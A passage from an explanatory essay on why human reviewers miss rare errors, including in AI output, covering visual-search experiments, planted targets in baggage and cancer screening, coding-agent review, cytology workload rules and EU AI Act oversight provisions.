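So when bad arrays are rare and the AI warns the observer that she has missed one, the warning is wrong about four times in five. (If she became less willing to call an array bad at 10% prevalence, as people usually do, she would miss more of them and about 30% of the warnings would be right.) She has good reason to dismiss most of these warnings, including some of the correct ones, which would explain why the AI stops helping her find bad arrays.

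It doesn't explain why she does worse than she would alone, because she could get her usual score by ignoring every comment. To do worse, she must either change correct answers to wrong ones or take less care over her first answer because a second opinion is coming. The bottom row of the table suggests how she could come to change correct answers. When she answers "bad" and the AI disagrees, the AI is usually right at 10% prevalence, so she should often change her answer. If she trusts or distrusts the AI in general, she will be wrong about one of the two kinds of disagreement.

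The registered experiment tests 12 people at four levels of prevalence (10%, 33%, 67% and 90%), with and without the AI. The 90% condition would help to identify the cause of the harm. At that prevalence, the AI's objections to "bad" answers would be right only about 6% of the time in the example above. The AI should hurt people at both 10% and 90% if unreliable comments cause the harm, but only at 10% if something particular to rare targets causes it.

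An AI second reader can be useful even when its positive predictive value is low. In the Scottish screening study, senior readers still found missed cancers among alarms that were nearly all false. However, they re-examined each scan with the suspicious region outlined, whereas Wolfe's observers learned only that the AI disagreed.

### Checking facts, ratings and answers

When people check text, an AI's apparent confidence can affect their attention as a prompt would. In an online fact-checking experiment, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. That saves time if the confidence is justified, but it means people look least closely at the AI's confident mistakes.

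People also follow an AI when its confidence is low and it is often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study from May 2026, examined 122 questions on which an AI's confidence was low, 76 of which it had answered incorrectly. When people saw the AI's two leading answers, they did much better than usual on the 46 questions it had got right, but no better on the 76 it had got wrong. On those 76, they adopted its wrong answer more often than not. The AI was wrong on most of these questions, so people can't have missed its mistakes because they were rare. They may have assumed that the AI was as reliable on these questions as it usually is, or found the same questions hard themselves.

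Experts who are asked to find an AI's mistakes also miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

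Recognizing an error also didn't guarantee that the experts would act on it. They rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had judged the AI's correctly.

If a better system got only 1% of its ratings wrong, a reviewer with those detection rates would catch between four and five of the ten errors in every 1,000 ratings and object to 99 correct ones. Her employer would have to deal with more than 20 unfounded objections for each real error she caught. If it asked her to object less often, she would catch even fewer errors. The experiment did not test this scenario, and her detection rates might well change when errors became rare.

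### Code that looks finished

Programmers increasingly let an AI agent write, run and revise code by itself, then decide whether to accept the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people doing this with Python tasks and recorded where they looked, what they clicked and how their heart rate changed. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in some it had a silent defect that passed the checks.

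People readily noticed a problem when a check failed. They often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the particular defect. Others never produced evidence that would have distinguished correct code from incorrect code. In a few cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them and misread it.

The last kind of failure resembles a radiologist who looks straight at a tumour and does not report it. The other two resemble a search that stops too early. But a radiologist can look at the whole scan, while a programmer has to work out which tests to run from an unlimited number of possible ones. She may spend a long time checking without running the test that matters, so time spent on a review is a poor measure of how thorough it was.

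Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about how they check its work. One said they examined a system's output at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." We would expect the same pattern from a searcher who lowers her quitting threshold as errors become rarer. Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake, and some did so deliberately. One person became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

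The interviews suggest that people check less after repeated success, but they can't show how many more errors get through. The experiment can't show this either, because it compared kinds of error, not error rates. A proper test would give two groups the same silent defects, with one group meeting them in every fifth task and the other in every hundredth. That is easy with pictures of toys and tools, which take a few seconds each. But if a programming task takes 20 minutes, a person in the second group would need more than 33 hours to complete 100 tasks and meet a single defect. Experiments on coding agents are therefore likely to use error rates far higher than those of the agents people trust most.

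### Noticing that a good AI has got worse

Someone who relies on an AI also needs to notice if it becomes less accurate, for example after an update or when the work changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* tested this on 60 people, using aids that began at either 75% or 90% reliability. Reliability then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and people could report that something had gone wrong.

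People were slower to report a problem when the aid had started at 90% reliability. Its reliability had to fall further before half of them reported one, and this difference remained after they had seen many cases.

Someone counting errors should have found the better aid's decline easier to spot. When reliability drops from 90% to 80%, the expected number of errors in 100 cases rises from 10 to 20. When it drops from 75% to 65%, the number rises from 25 to 35. Both aids make ten more errors, but the number of errors varies less by chance when errors are rare, so the first increase is about 3.3 standard deviations and the second about 2.3.

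People who had worked with the better aid seem to have demanded more evidence before reporting a fault. They were not simply inattentive, since their reports followed the size of the loss more closely than the others' did. Demanding more evidence prevents false alarms about a sound system, but it does more harm as the AI improves. If a model's error rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day will typically go from seeing one error a month to one every two days, provided she catches them all. If she misses most of them, she may see too few to notice the change for weeks.

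## Which measures help reviewers find rare errors?

If a reviewer misses errors because she rarely sees any, an obvious remedy is to show her more. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven changes to a bag-search task in 2007, such as forcing people to answer more slowly or having two people search together. The hit rate for rare targets rose only when they interrupted the work with bursts of bags in which targets were common, and told people after each of those bags whether they were right.

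In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers practised on 300 bags at 50% prevalence and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 bags each, with targets in half the bags, interrupted this search. With the bursts, volunteers missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one.

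That trade-off might be acceptable in a screening programme where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but screening would also take longer, because the bursts added 400 bags to every 1,000. Wolfe told WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, that airports could certainly make screeners find more weapons by planting more, and that passengers would hate the longer queues.

Two later studies, of cytologists and of newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts also raised d′. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d′ only with images for which rarity had lowered it. They also note that the effect of a burst fades over a few dozen cases. This is a problem for Wolfe's simpler version, a "booster shot" of several minutes' practice at 50% prevalence before the real work starts. If the effect fades that fast, a radiologist who reads one woman's scans a minute would lose most of it within the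 first hour.

Some of the measures that failed in 2007 may be worth reconsidering. Chen and Howe report that frequent decoys did help if they belonged to the same category as the rare target. Common tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun in 1% of bags. Pairs of searchers did no better than single searchers in 2007, but in a later experiment by Kunar and others, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, two readers missed fewer cancers than one.

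The low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But this method flags an item in every search, so an airport using it would have to open every bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect came back when other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item really was the target. Having to choose an item probably stops people from giving up early, but it does not change their criterion for saying yes or no.

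### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports already plant targets through threat image projection, software that inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners see more threats and get feedback they would almost never get from real threats, and their employers can measure each screener's hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

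The software adds little time because it uses bags that are already passing through. Adding whole cases, as a hospital would have to do with planted mammograms, takes much more. If real targets are rare enough to ignore, 1,000 ordinary cases need about 20 planted ones to reach a prevalence of 2%, 111 to reach 10%, and 1,000 to reach 50%.

It is less clear how much the system helps screeners find real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research which found that airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt new security systems early may well be better in other ways too, and the performance data are classified. Planted targets also remain rare. They made up about 2% of images in the study by Buser and colleagues, the same rate that laboratory researchers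 use for their low-prevalence condition.

The planted images can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

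Screeners could learn to recognize the fakes instead of the weapons. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners found every unrealistic image, they found only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair if the purpose is to keep screeners alert, but it is a weaker reason to use the hit rate to estimate how many real weapons they would find.

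An employer could plant errors in an AI's output in the same way, provided that somebody reliably removes them afterwards. A wrong dosage planted in a leaflet to test a translator is as dangerous as a real error if it reaches a patient. Planting is also limited at checkpoints where screeners see only the bags that raise an alarm. A planted image of a gun, shown with an alarm, tests how well screeners judge alarms, but planted images can't help them with bags they never see.

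### Planted cancers or a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe asked whether the second radiologist's time would be better spent on planted cancers. In their alternative, one person reads each image, with enough planted targets added to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, and gets feedback only on the planted targets. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planting, reasoning that a hospital could not deceive professional radiologists about it.

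The first experiment used letters on a noisy background. Planting raised the hit rate, and there was weak evidence that it raised d′. People also searched for 22.8 seconds before answering "absent", up from 13.5. The second experiment used blurred discs, which looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

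The two arrangements also differed in whose agreement was required. With planted cases, a report counted if the reader made it and either of two reviewers agreed. With double reading, it counted if any two of the three people agreed. If people had been equally willing to report targets under both arrangements, the planted-case rule would have let slightly fewer false alarms through. The planted targets therefore seem to have made people considerably more willing to report targets.

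Only seven pairs of volunteers did the double reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′. It also compared planted cases with a second reader rather than with no added measure. A clinic that can afford only one reader per scan might still find more cancers by using planted cases, if it can handle the extra false alarms.

### People find what resembles the planted targets

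In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 planted Ts, one at a time throughout the task, raised prevalence to 25%. The hit rate rose about as much as it did when other students got a single burst of 50 displays halfway through. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less. Students spent about 8% longer on displays without a target.

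The next experiments had two targets, a T and an O, and planted them in different proportions. When all the planted targets were Ts, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking with an 80%/20% mix of the two letters suggested that this was because people looked first at items resembling the more frequently planted letter. With that mix, the overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, which removed about a quarter of the misses, although people examined no more items before giving up. Misses in which people never looked at the target became less common.

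In the last experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planted targets helped even when people got no feedback on them, which suggests that people respond mainly to how often a target seems to appear. But without feedback, detection improved only for the letter that was planted more often. People also miss some planted targets, and with feedback they learn about those misses.

People hardly ever mistake an L for a T, so the two-letter experiments had little chance of showing a rise in false alarms. The absence of a rise is therefore weak evidence that planted displays are a better remedy than bursts. Chen and Howe's blurred discs are a better guide to scans, and to AI output in which right and wrong answers look alike. The planted displays also took substantial time, because the two-letter experiments added 50 of them to every 150 ordinary displays, or a third more work.

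For someone who checks an AI, the more serious limit is that planted errors direct attention to errors of the same kind. If a law firm plants invented court rulings in AI-drafted briefs, its lawyers will probably get better at checking that a ruling exists, but perhaps not at noticing that the AI has misdescribed a real one. The firm also has to know what its AI gets wrong, and a new version may fail in new ways. The best material to plant would be a varied and recent collection of real errors. The researchers suggest that mixing guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but they have not tested this.

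Directing reviewers' attention is also less useful if they miss targets at random. *Errors in visual search* suggests that little besides more time and attention will reduce misses of clearly visible targets.

### Changing the known cases that data labellers see

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in cases with known answers to train and score the labelers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested the effect of changing only the mix of these cases. Their 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images, to judge whether white blood cells were "blasts", a cancerous kind.

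A third of the images were known cases with feedback. The researchers wanted labels for the rest, of which 20% were blasts. Among the known cases, the share of blasts was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Using 50% raised overall prevalence only from 20% to 30%, and it added no work because the known cases were already part of the task.

When 20% of the known cases were blasts, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. The prizes may have caused this change as much as any impression of how common blasts were. Prize money of up to $30 depended only on the known cases, which people could not identify until they had answered. When half of those cases were blasts, a neutral criterion gave people the best chance of winning. An employer could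 use the method whichever explanation is right.

Epping and colleagues also tried correcting the answers instead of the people. Some participants gave a probability that a cell was a blast, and the researchers adjusted it with a formula fitted to the known cases:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The constant α stretches or compresses people's confidence, and β shifts all their answers up or down, much like moving their criterion after they have answered.

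With the 20% mix, correcting each person's answers separately raised the miss rate to nearly 60% and cut false alarms to about 3%. Anyone who reports only what is more likely than not should miss many rare targets, as the formula for the ideal criterion showed. When the researchers averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and corrected the average as well, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms still around 3%. Nine people who voted "yes" or "no" missed 28%.

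The method is promising for quick judgements that several people can share, such as content moderation. But it needs nine answers per case, and each picture showed a single cell, so reviewers did not have to search. When reviewers do have to search, as they do for tumours in a scan, combining their answers cannot recover a tumour that none of them looked at.

Adding people without such a correction can increase misses. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individual students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each person has a 49% chance of recognizing a target, a majority of three has about a 48% chance. If a single report is enough to flag a target, two independent readers who each miss 51% would together miss only 26%, but they would also pass on nearly all of each other's false alarms.

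### Rewards, reminders and lies

A reward for finding rare targets makes misses worse relative to false alarms, so in theory it should loosen the criterion. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested this online with three kinds of target and a time limit. In one experiment, rarer targets earned more points, which bought entries to a £25 lottery. People found the rare targets faster and missed fewer of them than in a similar experiment with equal rewards, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. In an earlier experiment, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2009) found that higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets, but two other papers contradict that finding.

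Employers would find this incentive scheme hard to copy. They can't fine a reviewer for a missed error that nobody knows about, and paying for every reported error would encourage false reports. To know whom to pay, they would need to plant known errors in the material under review.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested false feedback on volunteers who searched 500 mammograms. The researchers had inserted a cancer into 4% of the scans. After each block, some volunteers read made-up feedback that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. Compared with people who got no feedback, this group had a miss rate 1.6 standard deviations lower and a false alarm rate 1.3 standard deviations higher, with no reliable change in sensitivity (d′). False praise, given to other volunteers, had no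 effect.

The criticized group also took longer before answering "absent", though its members reported the least motivation. They seem to have changed their behaviour because they believed they were missing cancers, not because they felt more motivated. When the researchers told another group that it was making too many misses and too many false alarms, false alarms still rose and misses did not reliably fall.

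Two measures that involved no deception had mixed success. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses among people looking for letters but not among people looking for cancers. Reading a passage about the medical importance of the task did help with cancers. The miss rate was 0.9 standard deviations lower than in a group that read a neutral passage, false alarms did not reliably rise, and people spent longer on healthy scans. This is the most attractive result of the five experiments because the measure took only a little time and did not require lying to anyone. But each group had only 20 people, and none of them were responsible for real patients. Radiologists already know that missed cancers can kill, and a reminder that works once may stop working when it is repeated every day.

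False feedback has worse problems in a real job. A hospital that invents a 40% miss rate for a radiologist is lying to her about her competence, and healthy women will undergo extra tests because she believes it. If she discovers the lie by comparing figures with colleagues or with the hospital's audits, she will have good reason to ignore true feedback as well. The volunteers received four messages in one experiment, which is little evidence of how long professionals would keep believing them.

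True feedback might have some of the same effect, since a figure like the Boston radiologists' 30% miss rate could be sobering enough. A hospital could also tell staff that it plants cases without saying which ones. Constant feedback on ordinary cases is riskier, since the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined suggest that it can make people stricter about what they flag. Feedback on planted targets avoids this because the only errors it can reveal are misses.

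An employer could also choose reviewers who are good at finding rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested 141 students and found that five quick measures, including visual working memory and introversion, accounted for more than half of the variation in how well they found rare letters. The most useful measure was a search test at 50% prevalence, which correlated at 0.67 with performance at 10%. This test needed 54 displays to show 27 targets, while a test at 0.3% prevalence, roughly the rate in cancer screening, would need 9,000 to show as many. The better searchers took longer, so an employer who selected them would have to accept slower reviews.

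### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to keep the same mix of cases but change when the reviewer sees the AI's output. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection*, volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer, with simulated detection software. Its red boxes marked 60 of the 100 cancers, marked the wrong place on 20 other scans with cancer, and did not appear on the remaining 20. Volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each scan before seeing the boxes than when the boxes appeared immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. Boxes that appear later can't draw attention away from the rest of the scan during the first search.

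Both the delay and the boxes have to be compulsory. When volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to on only 34% of scans.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on coloured shapes from Wolfe's laboratory, in which an AI that objected after people had answered made them perform worse at 10% prevalence. But Kunar compared late advice with early advice, while Wolfe's laboratory compared it with no advice, so late advice could be better than early advice and still worse than none. Kunar's boxes also showed people where to look, as did the German "safety net" but not the AI in Wolfe's laboratory.

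People may also search less carefully the first time if they expect help. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image before the software's marks appeared than when no marks were coming. A hospital could guard against this by recording each reader's first answer and tracking how many of the marked cancers the reader had already found. The larger drawback is that the AI saves readers very little time if they have to search every case properly before seeing its marks.

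Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluate a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and the person never sees the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers calculated how this would have performed on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It would have needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

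The gain came from using the AI's correct answers more often. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker arrangement did about 12 points worse than advice. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

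For an organization whose main worry is an AI's rare mistakes, that 12-point loss matters more than the average gain. The AI in these datasets was right only 77% of the time. A simple example shows what could happen with a better one. Suppose that an AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no cases and people on 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases:

- The AI makes 10 errors, and the first person disagrees with 9 of them.
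- She also disagrees with 99 of the AI's 990 correct answers, so the tie-breaker gets 108 cases.
- The tie-breaker corrects about 8 of the AI's errors, but she also overturns about 10 of its correct answers.

The final answers contain about 12 errors, compared with 10 if the AI had worked alone. The arrangement would still be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were much more harmful than those it introduced. The tie-breaker also benefits because AI errors are less rare in her cases, occurring in 8% of them instead of 1%. The first person does not benefit in this way, because she still reads everything. Berger and colleagues also did not test real tie-breakers. They used answers from people who had judged ordinary cases on their own, and who might behave differently if they knew every case was disputed.

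### Checking a sample of the cleared pile

None of these measures helps with cases that no person reviews. To estimate how many errors the cleared cases contain, an organization can have people check a random sample of them, as some medical laboratories must do by law. If the sample contains no errors, the organization can still calculate the highest plausible error rate.

Let r be the share of the pile that contains a target. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, we want this chance to be 5% or less. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

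r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 in 100. The AI in the earlier example cleared 89,575 cases, of which about one in 3,600 contained a target. To rule out a rate that high, reviewers would have to check 3 × 3,600, or 10,800, cases and find no targets. That is 12% of the cleared cases and would take 180 hours at a minute per case.

A sample that size will usually contain no targets only if the AI's error rate is well below the rate being tested. If the error rate were one in 3,600, the sample would contain three targets on average. At one in 36,000, it would still contain at least one about a quarter of the time. If reviewers find three targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,200 to one in 17,000. The required sample also grows as the AI improves, because ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes ten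 times as many cases. The count has to start again after a major software update.

All of this assumes that the people checking the sample find every target in it. They are in fact searching for something that turns up once in thousands of cases, and they know that an AI has already called these cases normal. If they miss a share m of the targets, the rule becomes r ≈ 3/[n × (1 − m)], and the sample has to be larger:

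| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed if reviewers miss nothing | If they miss 30% | If they miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 3,600 | 10,800 | 15,400 | 21,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42,900 | 60,000 |

The volunteers in Wolfe's 2005 experiment missed 30% of tools at 1% prevalence, 36 times the prevalence here. In the phone game, players found only 27% of the rarest items. At that hit rate, 10,800 apparently clean cases would rule out only error rates above about one in 970. A reviewer who clicked "normal" on everything would record no AI errors, so careless checking makes the AI look better.

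The best protection is to plant known targets in the sample to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss. Adding 200 targets to the 10,800 cases would raise prevalence to about 1.8% and add less than 2% to the work. If reviewers missed 60 of the 200, their miss rate would probably be between 24% and 37%, and the organization could use that range to correct its estimate.

The planted targets must be as hard to find as those the AI lets through. In the earlier example of easy and hard targets, a reader missed 20% of all targets but 47% of those in the cleared pile. If the organization planted typical targets, it would measure the 20% miss rate and conclude from a clean sample that the error rate was below one in 2,900, when the correct limit would be about one in 1,900. Errors that the same AI cleared in the past and that were found later would make better targets.

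An organization could also mix the sample of cleared cases in with the flagged cases, so that reviewers would not know which cases the AI had cleared. In the example, the flagged pile holds 10,425 cases at a prevalence of 4.6%. Adding all 10,800 sampled cases would give a combined prevalence of about 2.3%, over 80 times the rate in the cleared pile. But reviewers would then see the flagged cases, which contain most of the targets, in a pile where targets were half as common as before. The AI's marks and scores would also have to stay hidden until the reviewer had answered, because they could reveal which cases the AI had flagged.

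Checking reviewers' reports adds work beyond reading the sample. If reviewers raise false alarms on 1% of the 10,800 cases, they will report about 108 harmless cases along with the two or three real targets they might find. Someone then has to establish which reports are right. At an airport, this may mean opening a bag before its owner boards, and in breast screening it means calling healthy women back for more tests.

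## What do workload rules and negligence law expect of the reviewer?

American laboratories that read cervical smears (Pap tests) already have to recheck some of the cases they have cleared. This is one of an unusually detailed set of rules on how people search for rare targets. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the rules to a 1987 Wall Street Journal article about "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year.

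Under the resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274 (eCFR), a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit is proportionally lower for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

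The figure of 100 came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official Gutierrez (2016). Some states are stricter. California's limit was 80 when Paxton wrote, and a table of proposed revisions to New York's standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, also has a limit of 80 smears.

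The regulation bars laboratories from using the ceiling as a target. A supervisor has to set a personal limit for each screener, based on the screener's performance, and reassess it every six months. But Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit set at the maximum. He had also never inspected a laboratory that had noticed its own breaches.

Before the laboratory reports smears that the first reader called negative, a second person must review at least 10% of them. The sample is random but must include women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. This review catches some errors, but it is a weak test of an individual reader. Suppose a reader examines 10,000 smears in six months, 50 of which show a serious abnormality, and misses 20% of those, or ten. A random tenth of her negatives would contain one of the ten on average, and a second reader with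 the same miss rate would find it 80% of the time. If the first reader missed 40% instead, the second would still find none of her serious misses in about one six-month period out of five. Including more high-risk women makes the review more likely to find a serious miss, and the sample is a better test for mild abnormalities because they are more common.

The regulation also requires that when a woman is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory re-examine any negative smears it has from her previous five years. Missed abnormalities should be far more common in these smears than in a random sample, although the discovery comes late for her.

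### Counting a slide that a machine has searched

The limit of 100 slides a day was set on the assumption that a person looked at the whole slide. In 2003, regulators began to require makers of semi-automated devices to state a maximum workload in the product insert, according to a government document on OMB.report. That year the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which selects 22 fields of view on each slide. A screener who sees nothing abnormal in them can report the slide as negative, but otherwise has to examine all of it. The FDA set the system's limit at 200 slides a day. In 2008, it set a limit of 170 for a rival system that selects ten fields.

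Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, criticized the trials behind these limits. The manufacturers had measured how fast people screened over part of a day and scaled the rate up to eight hours, without allowing for fatigue or breaks. The fastest screener in Hologic's trial was credited with 230 slides a day, but she worked at that rate for an average of 4.2 hours, which is about 120 slides.

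Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count slides. If a screener looked at the selected fields and then at the whole slide, that could count as half a slide, one slide or one and a half. In July 2010, FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* set the count at one and a half. Viewing only the selected fields counts as half a slide, viewing only the whole slide counts as one, and the day's total may not exceed 100.

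If a share f of the slides needs both kinds of review, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, and the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + f):

| Slides that go on to full review | Maximum slides per day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 10% | 166 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 50% | 100 |

This reflects the longer time a full review takes, but sending a suspicious slide for full review now uses up a whole slide of the day's allowance. If an employer hopes for 180 slides a day, a screener can legally reach that number only by sending no more than about 5.5% of them for full review. The rule may therefore encourage her to dismiss doubtful cells. Bredt reported a related complaint that the count penalizes screeners for finding abnormalities.

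At the legal maximum of 200 slides in eight hours, a reviewer has 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds, which leaves only about 2.4 seconds to look at each of the 22 fields.

He describes two small experiments, each with three screeners who were asked to work faster over six to eight weeks. In the first, daily output rose from 87 slides to 118, and the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Among the slides they called doubtful, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests the screeners had become stricter about what they called doubtful. In the second, daily output rose from 77 slides to 114, the share sent for full review fell from 38% to 19%, and the measured miss rate rose from 1% to 6.9%. Six people are too few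 for a precise estimate, but the results came from two laboratories and two machines.

Elsheikh also reports that in most of the misses in the research he reviewed, abnormal cells were visible in at least one of the fields the machine selected, but the reviewer passed the slide. His task force, set up by the American Society of Cytopathology, recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. It also recommended a full review of at least 15% of slides, which would limit the incentive to dismiss doubtful cells.

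The half-slide rule now covers AI. In January 2024, the FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system, which selects suspicious cells from a scanned slide and shows them in a gallery. Each case reviewed this way counts as half a slide, so a screener may review up to 200 a day. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* page advertises this as greater "workload potential" and cites studies in which each review took about half as long as before.

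FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a trial in which readers found 7.5 percentage points more of the serious abnormalities and cancers with the gallery than with a microscope. The timing study behind the workload limit is less convincing. It compared 12 screeners and found almost no relation between a screener's typical speed and her hit rate. But fast screeners may be more skilled, so the comparison can't show what happens when one person speeds up, which is what Elsheikh's experiments tested. Also, about 36% of the study's slides were abnormal, over three times the share that Elsheikh's screeners reported at their usual pace. With so many abnormal slides, the study is unlikely to show how fast people can safely work when abnormalities are rare.

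### Breaks for screeners and awareness for overseers

European aviation law limits viewing time instead of the number of images. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), screeners should normally view X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. With alarm-only screening, a screener may wait between images, so she could spend much longer at the screen before the rule required a break.

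The regulation also sets requirements for threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons for screeners to find. This gives screeners more targets and lets employers measure each screener's hit rate. The cytology rules provide neither extra targets nor individual hit rates.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of this tendency. The article doesn't limit the number of cases, require breaks or set a minimum hit rate. Awareness alone may not help much. The people in the 1992 flight simulator knew their software was not completely reliable, and many still missed its failures.

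When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The obligations for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amending law postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include both articles. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement,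 and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, including many medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

The cytology and aviation rules control some of the conditions of review, such as pace, hours, breaks and second looks. Article 14 mostly requires that good oversight be possible, and leaves those conditions to the provider and the organization using the system. None of these laws limits how rare the targets may become.

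### When a miss is negligent

Where no such rule applies, a court may have to decide what care the reviewer owed after a patient has been harmed. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the harm. A miss alone doesn't prove negligence, because competent colleagues also miss things.

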